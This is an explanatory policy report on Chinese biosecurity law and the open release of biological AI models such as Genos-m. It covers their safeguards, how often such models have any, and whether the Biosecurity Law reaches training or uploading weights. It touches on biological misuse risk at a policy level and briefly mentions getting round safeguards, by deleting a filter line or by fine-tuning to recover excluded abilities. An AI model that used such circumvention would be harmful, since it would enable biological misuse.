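# Chinese state policy on biosecurity and the open release of biological AI models

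## What is a biological AI model, and who makes the rules in China?

A biological AI model is a computer program that has learned patterns from biological data, mainly protein and DNA sequences, and that predicts how biological molecules behave or designs new ones. Researchers use these models to develop vaccines and drugs, but biosecurity specialists worry that the same abilities could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Companies and state-backed laboratories in China publish biological AI models for anyone to download. The Chinese state controls biological risk under a Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, and oversees AI mainly through a separate regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Whether either set of rules covers the publication of a biological AI model depends on what the developer publishes and which Chinese documents have legal force.

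### Protein models, genome models and chatbots

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty common kinds. Biologists write each kind as a letter, so a protein can be written as a string of text. A protein model such as AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from this string. Its input might be the 141 letters of one chain of haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood. Other protein models design new proteins. For example, a user of RFdiffusion specifies a target, and the model proposes a new protein that might attach to it. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) counts both programs as "biological design tools", a common name for models that learn from biological data and can help design proteins or other biological agents.

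A genome model takes in a stretch of DNA, which is written in four letters, and estimates which letters are likely to come next. If a doctor finds one changed letter in a patient's gene, a geneticist can give the model both versions of the gene. If the model rates the changed version as much less likely, the change may well damage the gene. The model can also generate new DNA by continuing a given stretch. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, cites the genome model Evo 2 as an example of recent progress in predicting the effects of genetic variation and in design at the scale of whole genomes.

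A general-purpose language model, the kind behind a chatbot, has learned mainly from human text and code. It can explain in prose what haemoglobin does, troubleshoot and suggest a next step. A protein model cannot do these things. It returns coordinates or letters, and the user has to know what to enter and how to interpret the output.

The two kinds of model also differ greatly in cost. Moulange and colleagues estimated that training RoseTTAFold, a popular open protein model, took four weeks on eight graphics chips and cost about US$10,000 in 2023. Training GPT-4, then the most capable language model, reportedly cost US$63 million. University groups and start-ups can therefore afford to build useful biological AI models, and many do. A regulator who watches only a handful of large companies will miss most of these developers.

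### Why nobody can take back published weights

A model's weights are a long list of numbers that store what it has learned, and the developer adjusts them during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. A developer who keeps them private can let outsiders query the model over the internet, and can refuse some queries, record who uses the service, or shut it down. Open weights, which anyone may download, remove all of those controls.

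Open releases also weaken any safeguard inside the software. Moulange and colleagues note that deleting one line of code disables the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an open image-generation model. Leaving dangerous data out of training is harder to undo, since there is no filter to delete. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that users may partly recover the missing ability by fine-tuning the published model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data.

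A developer also cannot undo an open release. Deleting the download page does not remove existing copies, which run without contact with the developer and can be uploaded to other sites. A government could punish the uploader or order a website to remove the file, but copies already downloaded would remain. To prevent misuse, a rule on open weights therefore has to take effect before the upload.

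### Two routes to harm

Biological AI models are a dual-use technology, meaning they can be used to help or to harm. A model that predicts which changes make a protein more stable can be applied to a medicine or a toxin. Chinese specialists discuss the problem in much the same terms as Western ones. The podcast notes for *AI × Bio* (2026), from CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, cover the question of whether existing safeguards are enough once AI can turn biological knowledge into workable designs. They also cover whether new safeguards belong in the model, in the tools around it, at DNA synthesis companies or in the laboratory.

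A general-purpose language model might help a novice cause harm that trained people can already cause, by explaining methods and correcting mistakes. Specialists call this lowering the barrier to entry. A biological AI model might instead help an expert design something harmful that no expert could design before, which they call raising the ceiling of harm. Moulange and colleagues expected well-resourced and technically competent groups, such as those tied to state weapons programmes, to be the first to misuse biological design tools. They also noted that making and delivering a harmful agent remained hard, and that as of 2023 there was no public record of anyone trying to cause harm with such a tool.

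The distinction matters for regulation because the usual chatbot safeguards fit only the novice's route. A company can train a language model to refuse dangerous questions, but a protein model receives a string of letters with no stated purpose, so the request often contains no grounds for refusal.

It has become less clear-cut since 2023, though, because AI agents, which are language models that can operate other software on their own, may now run a biological AI model for someone who couldn't run it themselves. The Frontier Model Forum cites a June 2026 RAND assessment in which agents managed the first steps of choosing and operating several biological tools. If that ability grows, more people will be able to use a protein model that only specialists can use today, even if the model itself doesn't change. A model that seemed harmless when it was released may therefore seem more dangerous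 two years later.

### The ranks of Chinese rules

Chinese documents on biology and AI range from criminal law to nonbinding advice, and English summaries often list them side by side. The *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), passed by the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, ranks the binding ones by legal authority. The NPC's Standing Committee legislates between the yearly sessions, and the State Council is the central government's cabinet.

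| Rank | Issued by | Force | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law | NPC or its Standing Committee | Binding; prevails over all ranks below | Biosecurity Law |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Binding; prevails over local regulations and ministry rules | Regulations on human genetic resources |
| Ministry rule | Ministries and comparable central bodies | Binding, within what higher rules allow | Implementing rules on human genetic resources |
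| Standard | Standards authorities | Binding if mandatory, voluntary if recommended | Technical safety requirements |
| Framework or guideline | Expert committees and agencies | Advice only | AI Safety Governance Framework |

The rules on human genetic resources, meaning human samples that contain genetic material and the data derived from them, show how the upper ranks of Chinese legislation relate to each other. The Biosecurity Law covers these resources in one chapter. The State Council's *Regulations on the Administration of Human Genetic Resources* (2024), first issued in 2019, add detail. The Ministry of Science and Technology's implementing rules, the *人类遗传资源管理条例实施细则* (2023), rank below both, and the ministry cites the law and the regulations in the first article as its authority.

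That citation matters because, under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, a ministry may not add to the obligations of citizens or organisations without grounds in a law or in a State Council regulation, decision or order. A ministry therefore could not require a licence for publishing model weights without such grounds. Only a law could make publishing them a crime, because Article 11 reserves crimes and punishments to the legislature. Article 82 lets provinces and large municipalities regulate many matters before the central state does.

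Under Article 104, new rules do not apply to past conduct, except for special provisions that better protect people's rights and interests. A future licensing rule would therefore normally not apply to earlier uploads, and in practice it would not affect existing copies either.

Standards are a separate system governed by the Standardization Law, which the Standing Committee last revised in 2017, according to NPC Observer's *Standardization Law of the People’s Republic of China*. Organisations must follow mandatory standards, but the state only encourages them to adopt recommended ones.

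Frameworks and guidelines do not themselves create duties. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute in Washington, describes version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework as non-binding but treats it as a possible preview of technical standards and perhaps of regulations. It seems right to read such texts as evidence of what officials may do next, but not to conclude that a developer who ignores them has broken a rule.

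Draft regulations also need to be read with care, because they are not binding. The Asia Centre for Health Security's survey of Chinese biosecurity governance lists regulations on biotechnology research and development among the country's instruments, but its footnote cites a draft that the science ministry released for comment in March 2019.

### Which body controls what

The NPC Standing Committee's *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) places the central leading body for national security at the top of the biosecurity system. The Asia Centre for Health Security identifies this body as the National Security Commission, which China's president heads. The body sets strategy and establishes the National Biosecurity Work Coordination Mechanism. Under Article 11, the mechanism's members are the departments for health, agriculture, science and foreign affairs, and the relevant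 military organs. The mechanism assesses the national situation, coordinates the departments, organises risk monitoring and investigates serious incidents. It does not issue permits, which remain the responsibility of individual departments. The article does not name the CAC or the commerce ministry, although other departments keep biosecurity duties within their own fields.

The National Health Commission, in effect the health ministry, handles disease surveillance and much of laboratory safety. Under the State Council's *病原微生物实验室生物安全管理条例* (2004), the regulations on pathogen laboratories, the health authority supervises laboratories working on human health, and the veterinary authority supervises those working on animal disease. Wu reports in *Navigating China's Evolving Approach to Human Genetic Resources* that the commission also took over responsibility for human genetic resources from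 the science ministry on 1 May 2024. Older accounts in which researchers apply to the science ministry for a permit are out of date on this point.

The Ministry of Science and Technology remains responsible for biotechnology strategy, research funding and research ethics and, according to the Asia Centre for Health Security, for the guidelines on dual-use research. The Ministry of Agriculture and Rural Affairs handles animal and plant disease and genetically modified crops. The Ministry of Commerce administers export control, the licensing of sensitive goods and technologies that leave the country.

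A different set of offices oversees AI. The CAC is the main regulator of the internet, data and AI. It guides TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which writes technical standards and the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260 issues both standards and advice, so its name on a document does not show how much force the document has. In May 2026, for example, it published ethics and safety guidelines for AI applications that create no new rules, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026).

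A protein model with open weights falls partly under several of these mandates but not fully under any of them. It is software, so the CAC has an interest; it is a product of biotechnology research, which concerns the science ministry; and foreigners can download it, which might concern the commerce ministry. Article 92 of the Legislation Law requires the departments in such cases to either ask the State Council for a regulation or issue a rule jointly. Both options require agreement between offices with different priorities, so they may be slower than action by a single ministry.

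### One Chinese term for biosafety and biosecurity

English-speaking specialists usually separate biosafety, the prevention of accidents with biological material, from biosecurity, the prevention of theft and deliberate misuse. Chinese uses one term, *shengwu anquan* (生物安全), for both. The NPC Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国生物安全法* (2020), the Chinese original of the Biosecurity Law, uses the term in both its title and the title of its chapter on pathogen laboratories. Translators choose between the two English words case by case. *Accelerating biosafety capacity building to ensure national biosecurity*, a bulletin article by Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), uses the same two characters for "safety" twice in its Chinese title, where the English version has "biosafety" and then "biosecurity".

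The legal definition of *shengwu anquan* is broader than either "biosafety" or "biosecurity". In Article 2 of the Biosecurity Law, the NPC Standing Committee included protection against dangerous biological agents, the health of people and ecosystems, the state's capacity to keep the biological field secure, and the stable and sound development of biotechnology. The law covers epidemics, invasive species and drug-resistant microbes as well as bioterrorism. An official who promises to strengthen *shengwu anquan* may therefore mean cleaner laboratories or a stronger biotechnology industry, and may not be thinking about the misuse of AI at all. Releasing an open protein model could even count as strengthening *shengwu anquan*, because the definition includes the development of biotechnology.

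We can learn very little about China's policy on open weights from a general statement that it takes biosecurity seriously. A rule may cover living material but not software, or online services but not downloadable files, or it may be only advisory. The question for each rule is whether it applies when a group in China uploads the weights of a biological AI model.

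## Which biological models have Chinese groups released?

Chinese groups have released both protein models and genome models. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, publishes Protenix, and the search company Baidu publishes HelixFold. Both models predict protein shapes, as AlphaFold does. Alibaba trained LucaOne on DNA and RNA as well as proteins. The biotechnology company BioMap built the protein model xTrimoPGLM with Tsinghua University. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, an April 2026 survey by the research institute Epoch AI, puts xTrimo's model among the largest in biology, with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters.

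These developers made separate decisions about training data, licences and safeguards, so one developer's practice is little evidence of what the others do. Genos, a family of genome models from BGI-Research and Zhejiang Lab, is the clearest case of an open release with state backing. BGI-Research is the research arm of BGI, a genomics company in Shenzhen. The Zhejiang provincial government founded Zhejiang Lab, an institute in Hangzhou, with Zhejiang University and Alibaba.

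### Genos and the human genome

The two organisations launched Genos at a genomics conference in Hangzhou on 23 October 2025, according to BGI's *Genos* (2025). They wanted a model for the part of human DNA that biologists understand least, the more than 98% that does not code for proteins. Some of this DNA controls when genes switch on and off. A control region can be far from its gene, so a model that processes only a short stretch of DNA may miss the connection. Genos can process a million DNA letters at once.

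The download page for Zhejiang Lab's *Genos-10B* describes three versions of Genos. The developers added Genos-m, a model of microbes, in June 2026. The table covers only these four models, and anyone can download their weights.

| Model | Published | Parameters | Training data | Licence | Safeguard stated on the model page |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genos-1.2B | October 2025 | 1.2 billion | Human genomes | MIT or Apache 2.0 | None |
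| Genos-10B | October 2025 | 10 billion | Human genomes | MIT or Apache 2.0 | None |
| Genos-10B-v2 | By December 2025 | 10 billion | Human and non-human genomes | MIT or Apache 2.0 | None |
| Genos-m | June 2026 | 4.7 billion | Genomes of bacteria, archaea and gut phages | Apache 2.0 | None |

Both licences let anyone use, alter and redistribute the model, including for profit. Neither asks the user to state a purpose.

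The lack of a stated safeguard is easy to understand for the first two models, because a model trained only on human DNA has had little chance to learn how pathogens work. Genos-10B-v2 is harder to judge. Zhejiang Lab writes that it added non-human genomes "to expand evolutionary context and sequence diversity" but does not name the species on the model page. The developers may have added only other mammals, which would serve that purpose well. A reader of the page cannot tell whether the new data included microbes or viruses, or whether anyone considered excluding them.

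### Genos-m and the microbes that live on people

Genos-m matters more for biosecurity because it models microbes, though its purpose is medical. The human body carries thousands of species of bacteria, and strains of the same species can behave very differently. For example, one strain of *E. coli* lives harmlessly in the gut while another causes food poisoning. Researchers usually describe a gut sample by the species it contains, which misses these differences between strains.

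The developers trained Genos-m to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence, using about 1.2 trillion letters from 69,056 species, according to BGI's announcement of 3 June (BGI, 2026). About a third of the data came from genomes that BGI had pieced together from the mixed DNA in human gut samples. When a user enters a gene or a whole genome, the model returns a list of numbers that summarises it. Similar sequences produce similar lists, so other software can use the lists to sort, search and compare sequences.

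The model also takes little computing power to run. Only two of its 32 sub-networks process any given letter, so about 330 million of its 4.7 billion parameters are active at a time. A consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory can process a stretch of about 200,000 letters, and a single data-centre chip can process the full million. A small hospital laboratory or a private individual could therefore use Genos-m without renting a computing cluster.

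BGI's main reported result is that Genos-m's summaries separate antibiotic resistance genes from other genes with an AUROC of 0.9896, the highest of the models compared. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen resistance gene above a randomly chosen other gene, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Genos-m also led in five of eight tasks on how much a gene matters to a bacterium's survival. On several other tests, it matched or came second to the much larger Evo 2.

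The team then tested whether gut bacteria can reveal who has colorectal cancer. Across 14 groups of patients and healthy people, information from Genos-m raised the average score from 0.86 to 0.89 when the software was trained on the same group, and from 0.72 to 0.77 when it was trained on a different one. The second gain is more relevant to a hospital, which would use the test on new patients, but 0.77 is still too low for a diagnosis. The developers ran these tests themselves, and the abstract of their preprint, *Genos-m*, limits its conclusions to the datasets and methods they used.

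BGI-HangzhouAI's *Genos-m* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists training data from bacteria, archaea (single-celled organisms that resemble bacteria) and phages (viruses that infect bacteria) from the human gut. The list includes no collection of viruses that infect people. This omission follows from the model's subject, and the developers do not present it as a precaution.

BGI probably did not exclude harmful bacteria from the model's training data. One source of that data is a public reference collection that aims to represent every known species of bacteria and archaea, which would include species that cause disease. Neither the model page nor BGI's announcement mentions removing any of them. BGI also lists identifying resistance and virulence in pathogens among the model's intended future uses, and a model trained without harmful bacteria would be poorly suited to that work.

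The model page, announcement and abstract for Genos-m do not discuss misuse. Someone at BGI or Zhejiang Lab may have reviewed the risks without saying so publicly. The developers did have a precedent in Evo 2, a model they compared Genos-m against. Epoch AI names Evo 2 as one of the few biology-specific models whose developers assessed the risks and tested for dangerous abilities before release, and excluded certain sequences of viruses and other pathogens from the training data.

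### Foreign models on Chinese accounts

Some uploads from China contain models that other people trained. One example is OneScience-Sugon's *AlphaGenome*, a version of a Google DeepMind model that predicts, among other things, how a change in DNA affects gene activity. The OneScience-Sugon account, which carries the name of a Chinese supercomputer maker, adapted the model to run on accelerator chips from the Chinese company Hygon. The package contains the weights, example scripts and instructions, and the account has posted the data separately. The page has no note on misuse. Another account, OneScience-Group, hosts 13.7 gigabytes of files for Evo 2 under the title *evo2*.

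The upload in the first case seems intended to promote a new chip. Scientists are more likely to buy one if it runs the software they already use, and Chinese laboratories have had trouble buying American chips. The upload adds no new biological capability, since DeepMind had already published AlphaGenome.

A copy of a model is beyond the original developer's control, but it keeps any safeguards built into the weights. If the developer left viral sequences out of training, as Evo 2's developers did, the copy has the same gap in its knowledge. Licence conditions and website filters are not part of the weights, so copying does not preserve them in the same way.

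A rule that applies to whoever trains a model would not cover the two OneScience accounts, which repost models trained by others. To cover them, a regulator would have to write a rule about publishing models.

### How many biological AI models have safeguards?

Genos is typical in stating no safeguard. Policy papers often say that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools have any. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) describes the source of this figure, an earlier Epoch AI survey. The original wording is "fewer than 3%" of "over 360" models, or about ten models at most. Villalobos and Atanasov counted data filtering, risk evaluations, refusals and access controls as safeguards. They prioritized recent models at the frontier of capability, size or scientific impact instead of sampling at random, and they noted that the most capable models tended to have more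 safeguards. The share among all biological models at the time may therefore have been even lower.

The 2026 survey is larger and more systematic. Epoch AI searched academic databases, found about 34,000 candidate papers and used language models to pick out those that introduced a relevant AI model. This yielded 1,196 models, nearly all released since September 2024. Language models also extracted details from each paper, and people reviewed 72 notable models.

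Overall, 3.2% of the models had a documented safeguard, about the same share as in 2025. However, Epoch AI's count now includes leading general-purpose language models, 95% of which have safeguards. Among all the other models, the share was 1.4%. Risk assessments were done before release for 2.5% of the models in the whole database, and most of those also came from the makers of language models.

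Epoch AI's test for safeguards was fairly strict. It did not count papers that merely acknowledged a risk or argued that the benefits outweighed it, nor did it count the removal of sequences for poor quality. Genos-m would not pass, based on what its developers have published. The survey may still miss some safeguards. Staff checked every safeguard that the software found, which removes false positives, but they did not check all the papers in which it found nothing. The survey could also have missed measures that a developer described only on a website. I would expect the 1.4% figure to remain small even if these errors were corrected.

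In the same survey, about 58% of the models came with code to run them, but only 23% came with open weights. The Genos developers went further than most of their peers by releasing weights.

The other widely cited figure, that 61.5% of the most worrying tools are fully open, comes from the Global Risk Index, a study by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. According to *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), the team collected 1,131 tools in eight categories, such as protein engineering and vaccine design, and chose 57 advanced ones for closer study. It scored each tool on abilities someone could misuse and on how mature and available it was, then combined the results.

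RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rates 13 of the 57 tools "red", meaning high concern, and 15 "amber", meaning they need case-by-case review. Zakaria says over 60% of the red tools are open source, which would be consistent with eight of the 13 (about 61.5%).

That percentage is based on only 13 tools, so it would have moved by almost eight points if the team had judged one of them differently. The scoring also favours this result somewhat, because availability raises a tool's score and open tools are more available than closed ones. The finding means that anyone can already obtain most of the tools that worried the assessors, but it doesn't show that dangerous abilities are more common in open models.

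Epoch AI writes that the United States and China together account for most of the biological AI models in its database, but the text does not give a separate figure for China. Epoch AI has data on organisations and countries for only about 72% of the models. It also withholds the details of safeguards from the public version of the database, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of Chinese models have them.

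*AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a weekend research event, reports that the Global Risk Index does not disclose which 57 tools it assessed. The paper ranks the United States first and Britain third among the countries that contribute to the index. It does not name the second, though China is the obvious guess. These sources do not show whether a Chinese model is among the 13.

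### Why groups give their models away

Releasing a model for free can bring its developers influence. Of the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's database, 253 adapt an existing model, and 58 of those build on ESM-2, a family of American protein models. Each adaptation normally cites the original, and people who learn to use one model may go on to use its successors. Universities produce most biological AI models, and an academic may value a well-cited paper more than licence fees.

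Zhejiang Lab, which developed Genos with BGI, cites open science and support for genomics researchers around the world as reasons for releasing the model. BGI invites outsiders to test Genos-m and contribute to it. BGI also offers Genos through its own cloud service, so the free model may attract customers to that service.

Uptake of the Genos models looks modest so far. A listing by BGI-HangzhouAI showed 60 recent downloads for Genos-10B and 15 for the second version, and the main page of Genos-m showed 12 in a month. These counts may understate use, because they exclude other sites such as GitHub and one laboratory can download a model once and use it for years.

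The Hangzhou city government also promoted Genos-10B on its English-language website, eHangzhou, in January 2026. The article, *Zhejiang Lab, BGI launch Genos-10B to decode genome's 'dark matter'* (2026), presents the model as a scientific advance and points out that its training data include Chinese populations, which reduces bias.

The central government's clearest show of support is for biomanufacturing, which uses engineered microbes or cells to make products such as medicines, food ingredients and plastics. In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology recognised 16 companies for applying AI in this field. According to van der Kley's *China recognises 16 companies as AI x Biomanufacturing pioneers*, 13 of the projects use AI for biological design. Nine of these design proteins, three improve the cells that act as factories, and one designs the chain of chemical reactions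 inside a cell. The other three projects use AI to control the production process. Some of the protein projects are narrow, such as one for making vanillin, the main flavour compound in vanilla.

Van der Kley thinks the selection was partly an attempt to reduce dependence on American design tools, though he says these may simply have been the best applicants. The ministry gave the companies recognition but no grant. He expects the announcement to signal to provincial governments, universities and investors that such projects deserve support. As far as he can tell, the companies were already doing this work.

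The ministry's call for applications is evidence that the state wants Chinese companies to build and use biological AI models, but much weaker evidence that it wants them to publish the weights. The call named seven areas, from protein design to quality control, and none of them was about open release or preventing misuse. A company could win recognition for a model it never releases.

Commercial interests may discourage open release. In *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, a review for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, Teran (2026) reports that ByteDance has expanded its work on AI and biology, and that Alibaba may be moving from open models to closed ones to make money. She also sees developers across the field relying more on private data, which gives them a reason not to release the resulting models.

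### What another open model adds

Most people who download these models will use them for ordinary science. A model that recognises resistance genes could help a hospital choose an antibiotic, and one that predicts protein shapes saves a drug developer months in the laboratory. Open weights extend these benefits to researchers who can't pay for a commercial service or aren't allowed to send patient data to an outside computer.

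There are also reasons to doubt how much harm the models could do. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the available evidence did not support popular fears about AI and biological weapons. It argued that researchers should look at all the steps needed to make a weapon, including obtaining materials, skills and laboratories, because a model can help with only some of them. The paper is almost two years old, and AI has improved a great deal since. But Teran's review, which covers developments up to April 2026, found that large biological models still struggled with cases unlike their training data and still did worse than specialised tools at specific tasks.

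Many releases also duplicate models that are already public. A Chinese copy of AlphaGenome gives a would-be attacker almost nothing if they can download the original. This argument is weaker for new models. Genos-m has similar functions to Evo 2, but it focuses on microbes that live on people and needs far less computing power. Whether these differences would matter in practice to an attacker is unknown, because its developers have not published any tests of this.

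The argument is also weaker when many groups rely on it. Each developer can truthfully claim that its model is only slightly better than the last, but after ten such releases the public tools may be much better than anyone would have agreed to publish in one step. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Steph Guerra, who led a RAND study on protection against AI-assisted biological weapons, says most dangerous thresholds "have not yet been crossed". She worries more about open-source tools than about drug companies' proprietary ones, which already have restricted access. If she is right on both points, the releases so far have probably done more good than harm, and now is the time to decide which future models need a check before publication.

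## What does the Biosecurity Law control?

The Biosecurity Law is the highest-ranking Chinese rule on biological risk, so it would be the most natural legal basis for a duty to check a model before publication. The law controls pathogens, laboratories and biotechnology research, and sets fines that can reach millions of yuan. None of its 88 articles mentions artificial intelligence or software. Whether it applies to a biological AI model depends on how broadly a few general terms are read, and the drafters seem to have written those terms with living organisms in mind.

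### Why China passed the law

Gao Hucheng, who chaired the NPC committee that drafted the law, presented the bill in October 2019. According to the NPC Standing Committee's gazette, he described biological warfare and epidemics such as SARS, Ebola and African swine fever as old threats that had not gone away. He said bioterrorism, the misuse of biotechnology and laboratory leaks were newer threats that had become prominent. He also said that Chinese law lacked penalties for some recent misuse of biotechnology. He did not name the cases, but less than a year earlier a scientist in Shenzhen had announced the birth of gene-edited babies.

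The drafters wanted to promote biotechnology as well as restrain it. Gao complained that China had few original biosecurity technologies and lagged behind in products and standards. The final law commits the state to supporting the biological industry.

COVID-19 broke out between the law's first and second readings. By April 2020 the drafters had strengthened the rules on monitoring and reporting disease. They had also added risk classes for biotechnology research, after legislators, government departments and experts warned that people could misuse the technology. The Asia Centre for Health Security thinks the pandemic sped up the law's adoption. The Standing Committee passed it on 17 October 2020, and it took effect on 15 April 2021.

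Article 2, in the NPC Standing Committee's text, applies the law to eight kinds of activity:

- controlling major new outbreaks of human, animal and plant disease
- researching, developing and applying biotechnology
- managing the safety of pathogen laboratories
- managing human genetic resources and other biological resources
- keeping out invasive species and protecting biodiversity
- responding to drug-resistant microbes
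- preventing bioterrorism and defending against biological weapons
- other activities related to biosecurity

The last entry in Article 2 is open-ended, and a lawyer could argue that it covers publishing a model. That argument would not achieve much by itself, because Article 2 only sets the law's scope. The duties and penalties are in later chapters, each with its own wording.

According to NPC Observer, the law has been amended once, on 26 April 2024, probably to prepare for the National Health Commission taking over responsibility for human genetic resources five days later. The amended version, the National People's Congress' *Biosafety Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024), lists the same eight activities. The published English translations are of the 2020 text.

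### From risk class to permit

Suppose a company wants to put the gene for a newly designed enzyme into yeast. Under Article 34, as the NPC Standing Committee passed it, the company may not do the work if it would endanger public health, damage biological resources or threaten biodiversity. Article 35 makes the company responsible for the safety of its own research and requires it to set up procedures for training staff, inspecting projects and reporting on them regularly.

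The company must then classify its own project by risk. Article 36 divides biotechnology research and development into high, medium and low risk, according to the harm it could do to public health, industry, agriculture and the environment. The departments for science, health and agriculture must publish the criteria and the lists of activities in each class. Researchers must respond if a project's risk changes.

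Low-risk research needs no permit under this chapter. Under Article 38, only a legal person established in China, such as a company or an institute, may do medium-risk or high-risk research. It must assess the risks, write a risk-control plan and an emergency plan, and either obtain approval or file a record with the authorities. The article does not specify which class needs approval and which needs only a filing. Approval for high-risk work and filing for medium-risk work would be the natural division, but an implementing rule would have to settle it.

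Lawyers have mostly interpreted these articles for foreign clients. Simmons & Simmons' *China’s new PRC Biosecurity Law* advises that a foreign organisation must work through a Chinese legal entity to do medium-risk or high-risk research in China. Covington's *China Enacts Biosecurity Law* (2020) concludes that a foreign company could use a Chinese subsidiary. Both readings fit the text. But Simmons & Simmons also describe the permit system as covering the application of biotechnology, while Articles 36 to 38 classify only research and development. The difference could matter for AI, because releasing a finished model looks more like application than research.

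Article 39 adds a system for tracing sensitive purchases. Departments draw up control lists of important equipment and "special biological factors", and anyone who buys or imports a listed item must register it and report it for the record. Private individuals may not buy or possess listed items. The law defines biological factors as animals, plants, microbes, toxins and other biologically active substances. Model weights do not fit that definition, and few people would class a downloadable file as equipment.

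Articles 74 to 82 of the NPC Standing Committee's text set penalties that vary widely. An organisation that carries out prohibited biotechnology work faces a fine of 1 million to 10 million yuan (up to about US$1.4 million). If it made at least 1 million yuan from the work, the fine is ten to twenty times the gains. The people responsible pay up to 200,000 yuan each, and the authorities ban them from such work for ten years to life.

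Failing to follow the state's safety norms for biotechnology research carries much lighter penalties. The authorities warn the organisation, order it to correct the problem and may fine it 20,000 to 200,000 yuan. The fine rises to between 200,000 and 2 million yuan if the organisation refuses to correct the problem or causes serious harm. The official English translation mistakenly repeats the lower range here. Buying listed equipment or agents without registering them can bring a fine of up to 1 million yuan.

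The Jamestown Foundation's *China's new biosecurity law gives limited insight into government priorities* calls the details on enforcement and legal obligations sparse. This seems harsh about the fines, which are specific, but it is fair about the obligations, because a company can be fined for breaking norms that the law itself does not contain.

### The regulation that stayed a draft

In 2020, Covington expected the permit system to need implementing legislation, but saw no public plan or timeline for it. The science ministry's March 2019 draft regulations on biotechnology research and development were already a candidate.

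The State Council has probably not adopted the biotechnology regulations drafted in 2019. The Asia Centre for Health Security's 2026 survey cites only that draft and refers to "draft regulations" when it summarises how China handles risky biotechnology. The State Council's plan for 2026, translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), names 24 regulations to write or revise during the year and dozens more to prepare, but the biotechnology regulations are not among them. The plan does leave room for unnamed projects on national security, and it would not mention a regulation that was already finished. But a survey written in 2026 would probably cite a final version if one existed.

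The State Council did finish a related regulation, the *生物医学新技术临床研究和临床转化应用管理条例* (2025), which has been in force since 1 May 2026 and governs clinical research on new biomedical technologies and their use in patients. It covers techniques that act on human cells or molecules to diagnose, prevent or treat disease, and that doctors in China have not yet used. This would include a new gene therapy, but not laboratory research on microbes or a protein model on a server.

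For the risk classes, the most detailed text is older than the law. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *生物技术研究开发安全管理办法* (2017), a set of measures on biotechnology research safety, also has three classes, though it names them slightly differently. An annex puts these activities, among others, in the highest class:

- research that must take place in a laboratory at the top two safety levels, because it uses the most dangerous human or animal pathogens
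- research on agents and toxins relevant to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1975 treaty that bans biological weapons
- research on newly emerged, highly pathogenic microbes
- artificial synthesis of microbes that can infect
- gene editing in humans that carries major risks
- any other biotechnology research with an equal potential risk

The ministry published these measures as a "normative document", which ranks below a ministry rule. Their status since 2021 is uncertain, because the law made several departments jointly responsible for publishing new classes. A cautious laboratory would still follow them, since a regulator would probably use similar criteria. The annex would give a model developer little help, because most of its entries refer to pathogens and none refers to computer models or data.

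### Does the law cover training, uploading and making?

The scope of the Biosecurity Law depends mainly on how Article 85 defines "biotechnology research, development and application". In Covington's translation, the term covers research, technological development and application, and other activities, conducted through the "understanding, modification, synthesis, and utilization of organisms". The activity must also use scientific and engineering principles.

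| Act | Does the definition cover it? | Wording that matters most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training a protein model | Arguable | "Understanding" organisms |
| Uploading its weights | Arguable, but less likely | "Application" and "other activities" |
| Making a designed sequence and putting it into a living cell | Yes | "Modification" and "synthesis" of organisms |

**Training.** A protein model helps researchers understand how proteins work, and organisms consist largely of proteins and the things that proteins make. An official could therefore argue that training such a model is technological development based on understanding organisms. An opponent could reply that a protein is a molecule, not an organism, and that a definition covering every program that learns from biological data would cover much of the statistics done in hospitals and on farms. A genome model like Genos-m fits the wording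 better, because its developers trained it on the genomes of whole bacteria to learn how strains differ.

Even if the definition covered training a model, that alone would not mean the developer needed a permit. The developer would have to manage the risks and choose a risk class. If regulators used criteria like those of 2017, a computer model could reach the highest class only through the entry for activities of equal potential risk, which would require a judgment that training it was as dangerous as working with live pathogens. Few current models seem likely to meet that standard.

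Uploading a model file does not modify or synthesise an organism, and the uploader may not be doing research at the time. To apply the law, an official would have to classify the upload as an application of biotechnology or as one of the "other activities". The ban in Article 34 covers applications only if they endanger public health or the environment. A prosecutor would struggle to prove this for a general-purpose protein model, because any harm would depend on what a stranger later did with it.

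Article 9 of the Ministry of Science and Technology's 2017 measures comes closest of any of these texts to covering the open release of a model. People and organisations must carry out a full assessment when they publish, transfer or commercialise the results of biotechnology research, to avoid major biosecurity risks. If a model's weights count as such a result, Article 9 would require an assessment around the time of the upload, which is roughly the check an open release needs.

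The assessment requirement would have little practical effect. Developers do the assessment themselves and do not have to publish it or send it to anyone. The 2017 measures provide for official action when someone breaks safety norms and causes an accident, or handles an accident badly, but they set no penalty for skipping the assessment. A regulator could try to use Article 75 of the Biosecurity Law, which punishes breaches of the state's safety norms. That would work only if the measures were still in force and counted as such norms, and if training the model counted as biotechnology research. If all of this held, the developer would face a warning and perhaps a fine of up to 200,000 yuan, unless the breach had serious consequences.

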